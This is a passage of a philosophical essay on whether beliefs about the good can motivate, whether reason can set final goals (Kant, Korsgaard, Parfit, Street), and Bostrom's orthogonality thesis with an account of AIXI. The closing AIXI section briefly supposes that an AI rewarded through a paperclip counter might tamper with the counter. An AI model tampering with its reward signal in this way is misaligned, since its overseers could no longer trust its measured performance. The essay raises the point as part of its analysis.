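2. If the agent then learns A, its credence that A is good becomes C(A°|A), its earlier credence that A is good *given A*. The thesis still applies, so this is now also A's desirability.
3. But learning A doesn't change how desirable A is, because V(A) was already a measure of how good things would be if A were true.
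4. Therefore C(A°) = C(A°|A).

A rational agent's credence that something is good must then equal its credence that the thing is good given that it happens. This equality can hold at one moment, but it doesn't continue to hold as the agent learns. Suppose you think all four true-false combinations of "the department hires Meane" and "hiring Meane is good" are equally likely. A reliable colleague then tells you that at least one of the two statements is true.

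| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hired, and it is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Hired, and it isn't good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Not hired, but it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Not hired, and it wouldn't be good | 1/4 | 0 |
| **Credence that hiring Meane is good** | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| **Credence that it is good, given that they hire him** | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The colleague has ruled out only a case in which the department doesn't hire Meane. That can't affect how good things would be if they did hire him, so hiring him should be as desirable as before. But the credence that hiring him is good has risen from 1/2 to 2/3, so belief and desire no longer match.

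The gap can be much larger. If you had initially given each proposition a probability of only 0.1, independently of the other, the same news would have raised your credence that hiring Meane was good to about 0.53, while your credence that it was good given that they hired him stayed at 0.1. Other news can separate the two by lowering the conditional credence. In *Desire-as-belief revisited*, Bradley and List (2009) use the news that A and A° aren't both true, which reduces the credence that A is good given A to zero. So, as Hájek and Pettit note, it doesn't help to claim that desire is only roughly equal or proportional to belief.

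Bradley and Stefánsson (2016) point out in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* that if the thesis were about ordinary people, everyday experience would refute it without any mathematics. Lewis's result is more surprising because it concerns perfectly rational agents, for whom weakness of will is not an issue. Even they couldn't keep their desires in line with their beliefs about the good while also learning from evidence in the normal way.

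### Which assumptions carry the proof

Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, thinks the natural place to resist is the assumption that someone could learn just that either the department has hired Meane or it would be good if they did. That would be an odd thing to learn. Even if learning always updates probabilities in the standard way, it doesn't follow that every proposition can be learned by itself. Bradley and List show that the thesis can survive if we separate facts from values. In their model, the probabilities of factual and evaluative states are independent, and the agent learns only purely factual things. If A's goodness is purely evaluative, such evidence can't disturb the match between the desire for A and the belief that A is good.

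However, ordinary evidence can cause the same trouble. Suppose you offer a dealer £500 for a car that looks sound. You are 80% confident that his accepting would be good for you, but if he did accept, you would suspect that the car was a wreck, and your confidence would fall to 20%. So your credence that his accepting is good differs from your credence that it is good given that he accepts. Bradley and List's model avoids this by requiring that no further facts, such as the state of the engine, affect whether A is good. They acknowledge that the least objectionable version of the thesis covers only propositions that specify every factual detail, and people seldom want anything so specific.

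Bradley and Stefánsson attack the assumption that learning A leaves its desirability unchanged, which they call Invariance. Lewis used Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which measures a proposition's desirability by how welcome the news of its truth would be. If you are nearly certain that you will survive the day, you won't be thrilled to hear that you will, and once you are certain, the news has no value to you. Bradley and Stefánsson quote Socrates, in Plato's *Symposium*, for the similar idea that people desire only what they don't already have.

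Lewis defended Invariance by considering possibilities described in every relevant respect, including what would be good in them. If a description stipulates that pain is the only good and that everyone is about to be in agony, he says he must count that case as good, whatever he actually thinks about pain. His opinion of pain affects only how likely he finds the case. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that a description this complete would have to include claims about its own goodness, and that an anti-Humean needn't believe in such claims.

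Giving up Invariance is less attractive if "good" means objectively good. Someone who hears that the town has built a hospital has no reason to become less confident that a hospital is good. Bradley and Stefánsson accept that the number for the hospital's goodness would have to move towards neutral, but they attribute this to how the scale is set up, since the ranking of possible worlds from better to worse stays the same. Their position is consistent, but it makes "the belief that A is good" a much less familiar belief than the one we started with.

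They also have a counterexample to the simple thesis that is easier to grasp than Lewis's proof. Ann and Bob fall off a boat and are about to drown. You are almost certain that saving Ann would be good, and equally certain about Bob. You want both of them saved about twice as much as you want either one saved. But if your desire for Ann's rescue equals a credence close to 1, your desire for both rescues would have to equal a credence close to 2, and no probability can exceed 1. If six friends were in the water and you wanted all of them saved six times as much as any one, your credence that saving any particular one would be good could be at most 1/6. The mistake in the simple thesis is to confuse how sure we are that something is good with how good we think it is.

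### Changing the decision theory or the meaning of "good"

In *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, Byrne and Hájek (1997) suggest three replies the anti-Humean could make to the proof. One is that it applies only to impossibly idealised agents, and another is that decision theory cannot express what anti-Humeans believe. McDowell might well prefer the latter, since he never claimed that a virtuous person's outlook consists of credences. But anyone who gives that reply loses a precise account of how judging and wanting are related.

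Their remaining suggestion is to measure desire by causal decision theory. Lewis's proof uses the probability of an outcome *given* A, but a causal theorist asks what would happen if someone brought A about. The two can differ. If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did, but if he hadn't shot him, Kennedy would probably have survived. On the causal measure, learning A can change how desirable A is, so the proof fails at that step.

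Williams replies that a version of the proof still applies to agents who are certain about what causes what. For such an agent, supposing that someone brought A about leads to the same probabilities as learning A. Its desires and its beliefs about the good could then be guaranteed to stay matched only while it remained uncertain about causes. This would be awkward for an intellectualist, who hopes that knowledge brings the two together. Williams allows that the argument doesn't work for one formulation of causal decision theory, but thinks that formulation has other faults.

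Hájek and Pettit propose that "A is good" might express a different proposition for each state of mind. Lewis assumed a single proposition A° for everybody, which stays the same as the agent learns. If "good" works more like "here" or "now", its content can change with the agent's credences, and the belief can keep matching the desire. For example, if calling something good means saying that you approve of it, the condition for your statement to be true changes with your attitudes.

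Lewis had anticipated this and thought it too easy. For almost any agent, we can find *some* proposition whose probability happens to equal the agent's desire for A, but we have no reason to interpret it as the proposition that A is objectively good. Hájek and Pettit answer that several serious moral theories do make evaluative words shift in this way. A consequentialist, who judges acts by how much good they can be expected to produce, may say that the right act for a doctor is whatever does the most good by her own probability estimates. What counts as "right" then depends on what she believes, even if what counts as "good" doesn't.

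The escape works, but it gives intellectualism little support. If "A is good" means "I approve of A", someone who learns that A is good learns about an approval she already had. Hájek and Pettit recognise this. They suggest that Hume wanted to separate desires from beliefs about a world independent of desire, and they grant that Lewis's results support him on that. The doctor's case is different, but it assumes that she already wants to produce as much good as possible.

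### The link that survives

The car dealer suggests another repair. How much you want him to accept should presumably depend on how good it would be *if he accepted*, taking into account what his acceptance would reveal about the car. Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, argued for a thesis of this kind. According to Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, it replaces the credence that A is good with the credence that A is good given A:

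V(A) = C(A°|A)

Lewis's proof doesn't apply to this. In the Meane example, after the news, the credence that hiring him is good, given that they hire him, stayed at 1/2, and so did A's desirability.

As Campbell reconstructs it, Lewis answered that Price's thesis amounts to a different view, which Lewis called Desire by Necessity. Let G be the proposition that something objectively good happens. On this view V(A) = C(G|A), so a rational agent wants A exactly as much as it expects something good to happen if A is true. Any two rational agents with the same credences would then have the same desires. Lewis thought this was "not the right form of anti-Humeanism", because he wanted a version that allowed rational people to agree on the facts and want different things. But he called it comparatively simple and unproblematic, and did not try to refute it. It is also closer to what an intellectualist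 needs than the thesis he did refute, since full knowledge of the facts, including facts about value, would determine what a rational agent wants.

John Broome's version allows for degrees of goodness, so it has no difficulty with Ann and Bob. In *Desire, belief and expectation* (Broome 1991), he proposes that a rational person desires things to the extent of their expected goodness. He argues that this is consistent with decision theory and that Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept it. *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis* (Nissan-Rozen 2015) challenges this view by proving that it can hold together with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases. So the proposed link between judging something good and desiring it may need further revision. But no one has shown that the two are unconnected, and Humeans can agree that they often go together. As Bradley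 and Stefánsson note, Smith allows that rationality may require certain desires to accompany certain beliefs.

A Humean can accept all of these equations because they have the same form as ordinary expected utility. V(A) = C(G|A) describes an agent that gives a value of 1 to every world in which something good happens and 0 to every other. If we replace G with "there are plenty of paperclips", the equation describes a clip-maker that wants each thing to the degree that it expects plenty of paperclips given that thing. Campbell defends a version in which G can differ from one rational agent to another, so it allows for the clip-maker. To exclude it, an intellectualist would have to show that rationality requires an agent to measure value by the objective good. Even then, an agent whose desires always matched its beliefs about the good might have cared about the good before it learned anything,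 in which case its beliefs would only have told it which things were good.

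## Can reason set ends of its own?

Immanuel Kant thought that reason gives every rational being at least one end and also produces the feeling that makes us take this end seriously. So he would have denied that an agent must already care about the good before reasoning can move it. Several later philosophers have tried to keep part of his view of reason without the rest of his system.

### Kant's search for an end that everyone shares

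In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), now usually called the *Groundwork*, Kant argues that everything in nature works according to laws, but only a rational being can act on its *idea* of a law. A stone falls because of gravity, whereas someone may keep a promise because she thinks promises ought to be kept. Getting from a principle to an action takes reason, so Kant concludes that the will "is nothing but practical reason". Human beings also have inclinations that conflict with reason, so its principles come to us as commands, or imperatives.

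Many commands apply to us only because of what we want. "Train every day" is good advice for someone who hopes to run a marathon and pointless for anyone else. Kant calls these imperatives hypothetical. Moral commands are supposed to hold whatever we want, and he calls them categorical. An end that I choose because I happen to want something can't support a categorical imperative, since its worth depends on my particular desires. So Kant looks for an end whose worth doesn't depend on anybody's desires. The argument goes roughly like this:

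1. If there is a categorical imperative, something must have absolute worth and so be an end for every rational being.
2. The things we want don't have absolute worth, because they would be worth nothing if nobody wanted them.
3. Our inclinations don't have it either, and Kant thinks any rational being would rather be free of them.
4. Beings without reason have worth only as means, which is why we call them things.
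5. That leaves rational beings, and each of them necessarily thinks of its own existence as an end in itself.
6. Every other rational being thinks this about itself on the same rational ground as I do, so the principle holds for all of us.
7. We should therefore treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means.

Philosophers call the conclusion the formula of humanity. Kant uses "humanity" to mean roughly our capacity to set ends and pursue them rationally. The formula forbids using people merely as means, so I may still use a baker as a means to get bread, because the baker can share the purpose of the sale. But if I borrow money on a promise I don't intend to keep, the lender can't share my purpose, so I am using him merely as a means.

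The weak step is from 5 to 6. Two chess players each regard their own victory as an end on the same ground, but neither has to adopt the other's victory as an end. The step works only if I value my existence because it is the existence of a *rational being*, and not because it is mine. Kant admits that he is only postulating this and promises to support it in the last part of the book, where he argues that rational beings have to think of themselves as free. But a being could think of itself as free and still value only its own freedom.

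In Korsgaard's well-known reconstruction of the argument, when I choose something, I take it to be good. It is good only because someone chose it, so I must regard my power of choice as the source of its goodness. I therefore have to treat that power as unconditionally valuable and, to be consistent, say the same of yours. But a source needn't have what it confers. A king can make someone a knight without being a knight himself. It also isn't obvious that choosing makes things good. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, says that his reason for reading a book is usually that the book is witty or explains something, not that he wants to read it. If he's right, the value of reading comes from the book, and we needn't trace it back to the reader.

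### Respect

Even if the argument worked, Hume would ask why anyone should be moved by its conclusion. Kant answers in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) that recognising the moral law produces a positive feeling, respect. People tend to treat their own wants as laws for everyone, which he calls self-conceit. Recognising the law humbles this tendency, which hurts, but we also look up to whatever humbles us in our own judgment. Kant says that his mind bows, whether he likes it or not, to a humble man who is more honest than he is, though he may bow to a great lord without his mind bowing.

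This resembles Spinoza's view that knowledge of good and evil restrains a passion only by being an affect itself. But Kant thinks reason causes the feeling and needs no earlier desire to work on. He does think that only a creature with feelings to humble can feel respect, though he adds that a perfectly rational being wouldn't need it.

As evidence, Kant describes a man whose prince threatens to hang him unless he gives false testimony against somebody honest. The man may not be sure what he would do, but Kant expects him to admit that he *could* refuse, however much he loves life. Most people would probably agree that he could. Hume could agree too, because he would attribute the refusal to a calm passion such as a regard for justice. Kant himself says that we can never be certain from experience that anyone has acted from duty alone.

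Kant also concedes that no human being can explain how pure reason moves us, so he can't supply the mechanism that Russell demanded from Korsgaard. He appeals instead to what he calls a fact of reason, our consciousness of the moral law as binding on us, from which we know that we can act on it. This will persuade people who find such a consciousness in themselves, but it gives us no reason to think that every intelligent being has it.

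### Nagel on where desires come from

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel tried to show, without relying on Kant's account of freedom, that reasons could move us. He accepts that anyone who acts intentionally wants to do what they are doing. But he points out that some desires, such as hunger, come over us, while we arrive at others by deliberating. If Anna decides that she has a reason to phone her father, and so wants to phone him, her desire is a result of seeing the reason, so we can't cite it to prove that the reason depended on her wanting something.

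Anna's desire might still come from an older one, such as affection for her father. Nagel's main test case is prudence. Suppose a man who will spend January in the north of Norway sees a warm coat at half price in June. He has no craving for warmth, but he has a reason to buy the coat. A Humean will say he must have a present desire for his future comfort. Nagel thinks this gets the order wrong. The man has that desire because he recognises that he will have a reason to keep warm, and that January will be as real as June. If he couldn't see this, he would be thinking of his own future as though it belonged to somebody else.

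Nagel then applies the same thought to other people. If someone is standing on my foot and won't move, I resent it as well as dislike it, which suggests I think my pain gives him a reason to get off. But then his pain would give me a reason to move if I were standing on his foot, unless I believe I am somehow more real than he is. Nagel concludes that reasons are never reasons for only one person, so a reason to relieve somebody's suffering is a reason for everyone who could relieve it.

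Parfit notes that Nagel later accepted that some reasons do belong to only one person. This raises a problem for the case for prudence as well. If I can say that a reason is yours and not mine, then perhaps the man in June can say that a reason is January's and not today's. Parfit thinks "I" and "now" are alike in this respect, and he uses the likeness to attack the common view that rationality requires us to look after our own interests over our whole lives.

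But Nagel didn't show that recognising a reason has ever produced a desire by itself. A Humean can still say that the man in June already cares about his future, as nearly everyone does, and that only someone who cares about his future finds the coat worth buying.

### What acting commits us to

Korsgaard argued in 1986 that doubts about whether reason can move us rest on doubts about what it can conclude. She later proposed some conclusions that reason can reach. Her view is a form of constitutivism, which *Shmagency revisited* (Enoch, 2011) describes as a family of views that try to ground norms in standards, motives or aims that belong to the nature of action and agency.

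In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard explains the idea with a house. A house is a shelter, so one that lets in the rain is a bad house, and the builder needs no further argument that houses should keep the rain out. A person who isn't trying to make a shelter isn't building a house. Korsgaard thinks action has a standard of this kind. On her view, to act is to make *yourself* the cause of what happens, rather than letting an impulse in you cause it. You can do that only if you are unified enough to act on a principle, and she argues that the principle has to be Kant's categorical imperative.

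Her earlier book *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) has a more intuitive version of the argument. Human beings can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. To answer, we rely on some description under which we value ourselves, such as being a mother, a doctor or someone's friend. We can give up any one of these descriptions, but not all of them, because we would then have no reason to do anything. So whoever acts for reasons must value being a creature that needs such descriptions, and Korsgaard takes this to be the same as valuing one's humanity. She then argues that reasons are public rather than private to each person, so we must value other people's humanity too.

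G. A. Cohen's reply, printed in the same book, describes a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. He steps back from his impulses and sometimes does hard things because his code requires them. He seems to have everything Korsgaard says an agent needs, but he does not respect the humanity of outsiders. Korsgaard answers that his obligations to the code are real in a sense, and that further reflection would lead him to give it up. This second point depends on her claim that reasons are public. Without that claim, her argument shows only that agents need some principle, and the Mafioso can keep his.

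### Why be an agent?

Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, raises a problem that remains even if every step of Korsgaard's argument works. He imagines someone who accepts that agents must aim at constituting themselves, but asks why they should be an agent. This person is happy to be a *shmagent*, which is very like an agent but lacks that aim, and to perform shmactions instead of actions. Similarly, the rules of chess specify how to play chess but give no reason to play it instead of a slightly different game.

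A common reply is that we can't opt out of agency as we can opt out of chess. Anyone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already deliberating, and so already acting as an agent. Enoch doesn't think this helps, because even if you couldn't stop playing chess, you might still have no reason to care about checkmate. That seems right, since we can't escape gravity either, and that doesn't give us a reason to value it.

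A better reply, from *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, is that the question may not need an answer. The nature of agency could give agents authoritative reasons even if nobody has a reason to be an agent. A parent, for instance, has reasons to feed her child whether or not she had any reason to become a parent. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) also holds that philosophers have overestimated the objection, because both sides have misunderstood where agency's norm gets its authority.

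The example of the parent shows that a role can come with reasons that don't depend on a reason for taking it up. But the example relies heavily on something most of us already believe, that children's needs matter. Constitutivists hoped to derive norms from agency without assuming any such belief.

Enoch's character also matters to the question of final goals, whether or not he deserves an answer. Korsgaard's definition of action is demanding. Among other things, it requires an agent to be unified under a principle and to treat reasons as public. A more demanding definition makes it easier to show that agents have certain commitments, but fewer things then count as agents. As with her 1986 argument, an excellent planner could fall outside the definition and go on pursuing its goals.

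### Would fully rational agents want the same things?

Although Michael Smith defends the Humean theory of motivation, he sides with Kant on this question. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he says that what you have reason to do is what you would want yourself to do if you were fully rational, and that all fully rational agents would converge on the same desires about what to do in any given situation. He defines a fully rational agent as one who has all the relevant true beliefs, has no false ones, and deliberates well.

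Deliberating well includes making your desires more coherent and unified. Suppose a woman can't bear the thought of dogs suffering but doesn't care about pigs. If she looks for a difference that would justify this and finds none, she may come to care about animal suffering in general, since that general concern makes sense of the particular one. Her new concern would be a final goal, not a means to anything she wanted before. So reasoning can give someone a final goal in this way if they already have desires for it to unify.

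The convergence claim goes much further, because it requires agents to end up with the same desires whatever desires they start with. The clip-maker's desires are already about as unified as desires can be, so coherence gives it nothing to correct, and neither do further facts. Smith's evidence is that moral argument tends to produce agreement, as it eventually did over slavery. But everyone in those arguments was human, with similar sympathies and fears, so Hume would have expected some agreement too. Smith allows that convergence might fail, and thinks there would then be no moral facts.

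In *A Constitutivist Theory of Reasons* (2013), Smith tries to derive some of the shared desires. An ideal agent would be excellent at finding out what the world is like and at realising its desires. But desires can spoil judgment, as when a man is so desperate to believe his novel is good that he misreads every review. Smith infers that an ideal agent must want not to interfere with its own capacities, then extends this to its later selves and to other agents, on whom it also depends. He concludes that an ideal agent would want to help others and not interfere with them.

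Smith's argument is ingenious, but an agent whose desires happened to leave its judgment alone wouldn't need another desire to protect that judgment. And if I depend on other people, that gives me a reason to want them not to interfere with me. Smith also needs to show that I have a reason not to interfere with them, and he has the same difficulty here that Kant had in moving from the value of my humanity to the value of yours.

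### The man who doesn't mind Tuesdays

Parfit makes the more modest claim that a few preferences are irrational in themselves. He thinks Hume was wrong to suppose that reasoning is concerned only with beliefs. There are also reasons for acting, so a desire can be open to rational criticism without being false if it is for something we have no reason to want.

Parfit exempts many desires from this criticism. Some people love cold showers and others hate them, and neither group is making a mistake. Many people can't stand the squeak of chalk but don't mind other squeaks that sound much the same. Nagel imagined someone who wants there to be parsley on the moon because he likes the idea, and Parfit calls this "an excellent whim". Criticism is more plausible for preferences *between* pains or pleasures. Even then, someone who chooses the worse of two pains may want to do penance or toughen himself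 up.

To rule out every such excuse, Parfit imagines a man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays. The man knows that an operation next Tuesday would hurt far more than one on Wednesday, that he would be the one suffering, and that Tuesday is just a name in a conventional calendar. He still chooses Tuesday. Parfit argues that the date gives him no reason to prefer the agony, and that preferring the worse of two pains for no reason is irrational.

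People might distrust their reaction to such a bizarre case, so Parfit compares it with attitudes closer to our own. Many people care less about pains that are further off. He imagines a man who cares fully about pain in the next twelve months and half as much about any pain after that. This man would choose three weeks of pain in thirteen months over two weeks of pain in eleven months. Another man gives generously to victims of a flood within a mile of his home, and nothing to those a quarter of a mile beyond. Both men care less about equal suffering because it falls beyond an arbitrary line.

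Parfit objects that the man treats equal pains differently because of when they occur, and that timing isn't the sort of thing that could justify this. In a later interview, Parfit (1995) similarly says that an ordeal won't be any less painful, or any less ours, because it is further off. A Humean can agree with all of this and reply that the man cares about the date as well as the pain. The dispute then depends on whether we can just see that the date is irrelevant. Most of us think we can, but Podgorski (2025) observes in *Rationality and Time Bias* that it is surprisingly hard to explain why some ways of caring about time are rational and others aren't.

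Parfit later generalised the argument in *On What Matters*. As Sobel (2011) sets it out in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, the argument is that we have reasons now to avoid future agony, that theories basing all reasons on the agent's desires can't account for these reasons, and that we should therefore reject such theories. Sobel accepts that we have these reasons, so a defence of the theories has to show that they *can* account for them. One way is to say that agony involves a strong desire for it to stop, and that this future desire already gives us a reason today. That would deal with Parfit's man, who minds the pain when Tuesday comes. But it relies on Nagel's idea that reasons carry over from one time to another, and a Humean would have to explain why someone who doesn't now care about his future desires should accept that idea.

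### Street's defence of him

Sharon Street, who studied under Korsgaard, replied with *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She thinks the man seems irrational mainly because we haven't imagined him in enough detail. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a critical response, describes the two ways she adds that detail.

On one version, his preferences change at midnight. All through Monday he wants the operation on Tuesday, and on Tuesday he is horrified and tries to cancel it. This fits what Parfit wrote, since the man cares in the normal way about what is happening to him on a Tuesday. But it is almost as if a different person took over his body every Tuesday, and the people who had it on the other days arranged for him to get all the pain. Part of what bothers us may then be that they are treating him badly, not that anyone is being irrational.

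In the other version, the man, whom Street calls Indy, keeps the same preferences all week and still doesn't mind the pain when Tuesday comes. He feels it, but with the detachment of a monk walking on hot coals, so it isn't clear that he suffers as we would. Choosing Tuesday for the operation then looks fairly sensible.

The critical response is that Indy isn't indifferent to pain merely because it falls on a Tuesday. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice that pain had stopped bothering him and work out what day it was. His preference follows a real difference in how the pain feels. To test the preference Parfit had in mind, we should offer him a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday, without his usual detachment, and moderate suffering on Wednesday. If Indy picks Wednesday, he cares about suffering and not about the date. If he picks Tuesday, he seems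 as irrational as Parfit said.

This is a good objection to Indy as a stand-in for Parfit's man, but it doesn't show that a man who picked Tuesday would be making a mistake. Like Parfit, it finally relies on our sense that he would be. Street has a general reason to resist that, which is that the content of an agent's reasons depends on the agent's "particular, contingently given, evaluative starting points" (quoted by Walden). On her view, someone who doesn't care about pain on Tuesdays, and can remain indifferent to it consistently and with full awareness, has no reason to avoid it.

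Street's view has a much uglier consequence. If a perfectly consistent Caligula wanted above all to torture people, and had no other value that conflicted with this, Street would have to say that he had reason to torture them. She softens this by pointing out that no real person is likely to be so consistent, and that the rest of us may still have reasons to stop him. Even so, many people will think that a theory with this result must be false.

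Street replies that realists are in a worse position. If one set of values is true regardless of what anyone cares about, it could have been any of countless consistent sets, including Caligula's and that of someone who lives to count blades of grass. She thinks we would then have no more reason to expect ours to be the true one than to expect a particular lottery ticket to win. The comparison is shaky, because we know from how lotteries work that the tickets have equal chances, whereas nobody has shown that "agony is bad" and "agony is good" start out equally likely to be true. But a realist who makes this objection has to begin from some values of his own, and a consistent Caligula could do the same.

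### How much would each view prove?

These philosophers are often grouped together as people who think that reason can set ends, but their arguments would establish quite different things.

| View | What it would establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Kant | A limit on how we may pursue any end, and two broad ends: our own perfection and other people's happiness | Which projects to take up, and how much to help |
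| Nagel | Reasons carry over to other times and, in the original version, to other people | What reasons there are to begin with |
| Korsgaard | A standard that anyone who acts is subject to and can fall short of | Whether something that only resembles an agent is subject to it |
| Smith (1994) | A single set of desires about what to do in each situation | What those desires are |
| Parfit (1984) | A few preferences are ruled out | Nearly everything else, including whether to care about other people |

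Only Smith's convergence claim comes close to determining all of an agent's final goals, and it has the least support. Kant's view would allow the clip-maker to spend most of its time on paperclips as long as it kept its promises, used nobody merely as a means and sometimes helped people. Nagel's principles would give an agent no goals in a world where nobody had a reason for anything.

Parfit's view is harder to apply. He says that it is irrational to want something that is in no respect worth wanting, and this might count against the clip-maker. But his clearest cases all involve someone who already cares about suffering and treats some of it differently for an arbitrary reason, which the clip-maker does not do. Parfit also says that a person with no concern for others is deplorable but may not be irrational. And if wanting parsley on the moon is an excellent whim, it is hard to say what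 is wrong with wanting a thousand paperclips.

All five views also allow an agent to understand the standard and fail to meet it. Kant needed imperatives because human wills don't automatically follow reason, and Korsgaard needed the idea of a defective action to explain how people can act badly. Parfit's man already knows every ordinary fact about his operation. Parfit calls his preference irrational, but doesn't claim that explaining this to him would get him to book the operation for Wednesday.

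## What does the orthogonality thesis claim, and what supports it?

An agent could fall short of every standard that Kant, Korsgaard and Parfit proposed and still be very good at getting what it wants. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". His examples include an artificial intelligence that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and one that wants only to calculate digits of pi.

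Bostrom thinks we find such minds hard to take seriously because we judge all minds by human ones. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem to have had very different personalities, but their brains were nearly identical compared with the full range of possible minds. Even an intelligent alien would have evolved, so it would probably care about things like food, injury or its offspring. An artificial mind needn't care about any of these. This is a good reason not to assume that machines would share our goals, but it doesn't show that they could have just any goal.

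The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple mind may not have enough memory for a complicated goal. A goal also counts as an agent's own only if it guides the agent's decisions, which may take some intelligence. An intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid and can alter itself probably won't stay intelligent for long.

"In principle" means that the combination of intelligence and goal is logically possible. Bostrom adds in a footnote that giving a superintelligence (an AI that far outperforms humans) a chosen goal might still be hard in practice, even for people who knew how to make it intelligent. Parfit's man who doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays is not a counterexample, because intelligence here means only instrumental skill.

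### If Hume was wrong about motivation

Bostrom's defence of the orthogonality thesis doesn't rely on Hume's view that beliefs can't motivate without a desire. He describes three ways the thesis could hold even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves. This matters because Hume's arguments have gaps, and without his view, someone could object that a sufficiently intelligent agent would form beliefs about what is good, and that these beliefs would give it new goals.

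An agent's standing desire, such as the clip-maker's desire for paperclips, might be strong enough to override any motivation that comes from its beliefs. This is compatible with motivational internalism, which claims only that moral beliefs provide *some* motivation, but not with Socrates' view that people always do what they know to be better.

Alternatively, an agent might become extremely intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that would motivate it. It could learn to predict what people will call good without forming any opinion about what is good, as an atheist can learn to predict what a priest will say about sin. This seems the most promising of Bostrom's suggestions, because it doesn't depend on which of two motives is stronger.

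Bostrom also suggests that someone might build a powerful system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire. Theories about how beliefs motivate people wouldn't apply to it. But it's unclear what it would mean for such a system to have a final goal, unless a goal is just whatever outcome the system reliably brings about.

He treats moral realism in a similar way. Suppose there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully understands them will necessarily act on them. An agent might still plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty this understanding requires. Because the thesis makes no claim about agents that are rational in the thick sense, it is compatible with moral realism, and even with a very strong form of internalism. To refute it, a realist would have to show that an agent without moral understanding must also be worse at predicting or planning.

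### An ideal agent that could have any goal

Bostrom argues for the thesis only briefly. Stuart Armstrong, his colleague at Oxford, defends it at greater length in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), but concedes that it is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complicated that checking what they are would keep the agent from getting much done. He also makes a claim only about which agents could exist, not about whether an agent would keep its goal as it became more intelligent.

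In an online draft of *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong says he will have succeeded if people who expect a clever enough AI to work out the right morality start arguing for this instead of assuming it. He defends the thesis first for agents that could exist in theory, then for AIs about as capable as humans, and finally for superhuman ones.

In theory, if we can measure how well an agent is achieving a goal, we can turn the measurement into a reward, a number that goes up when the agent does well. Armstrong takes the theoretically best reward-seeker to be AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI acts in cycles. In each cycle it performs an action, then receives an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward, such as 1 for winning a game of chess. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes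 its rule for choosing an action in one line:

aₖ = arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) Σ_{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| k, m | The present cycle and the last cycle of the agent's life |
| aₖ, oₖ, rₖ | The action, observation and reward in cycle k |
| q | A computer program that might describe how the environment works |
| U | A universal computer, which runs q on the agent's actions and produces observations and rewards |
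| ℓ(q) | The length of q in bits |
| Σ | Add up over everything written below the sign |
| max, arg max | The highest score available, and the action that achieves it |

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum covers every program that would have produced what the agent has experienced so far, followed by the future it is considering. Each program has a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), so a program that is one bit shorter counts twice as much, which favors simple explanations. AIXI learns by discarding programs that its experience contradicts. The expression in round brackets adds up the rewards from now until the end of the agent's life. The alternating Σ and max signs describe how the agent plans. It averages over what might happen next and assumes that it will choose the best action at each later step.

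Suppose AIXI has one cycle left and can go left or right. Two programs fit its experience, one 3 bits long and the other 5 (real ones would be far longer). The shorter program predicts a reward of 1 for going left and nothing for going right, and the longer one predicts the reverse. Going left scores 1 × 1/8 + 0 × 1/32 = 1/8. Going right scores 0 × 1/8 + 1 × 1/32 = 1/32, so AIXI goes left.

If we put a minus sign in front of the rewards in the round brackets, the agent still gives the same weights to the same two programs. But going left now scores −1/8 and going right scores −1/32, so it goes right. The two agents make the same predictions but take opposite actions. Rewards also appear in the last sum, but only as something else to predict. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) keeps the two roles apart by defining the agent's predictions before introducing any reward function.

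Unlike the examples of the clip-maker and the curer, this formula describes exactly how an agent can learn, and plan as well as its information allows, without its learning or planning determining its goal. We could replace the expression in round brackets with any other function of what the agent observes, and the rest of the formula would still work. So the formula refutes the claim that ideal prediction and planning *by themselves* must lead to a particular goal.

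But no computer can run AIXI. Hutter calls it "limit-computable", meaning a computer could produce better and better approximations to its choice but couldn't generally tell when it had reached the right answer. Somebody could therefore accept everything above and still hold that agents small enough to exist can have only certain goals. Hutter does describe a computable approximation that learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and Pac-Man by trial and error, without knowing the rules. The same program pursued whatever each game rewarded, although these games are much simpler than the real world.

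AIXI is also the best agent only in a limited sense. Hutter reports proofs that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some, and that a variant of AIXI eventually does as well as an agent that knew its environment from the start. He expects stronger results but doesn't claim to have proved them. AIXI remains an important reference point, and *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats universal AI, the theory AIXI belongs to, as the endpoint of a scale of machine intelligence.

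AIXI also can't have just any goal, because its goals can only concern its own inputs. If we reward it whenever a counter registers a new paperclip, its goal is the reward, not the paperclips, so it might get more reward by tampering with the counter. It also does its calculations from outside the world it acts in and can't rewrite itself, so it can't show what happens to an agent's goals when the agent can examine and change them.

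### Agents we could build

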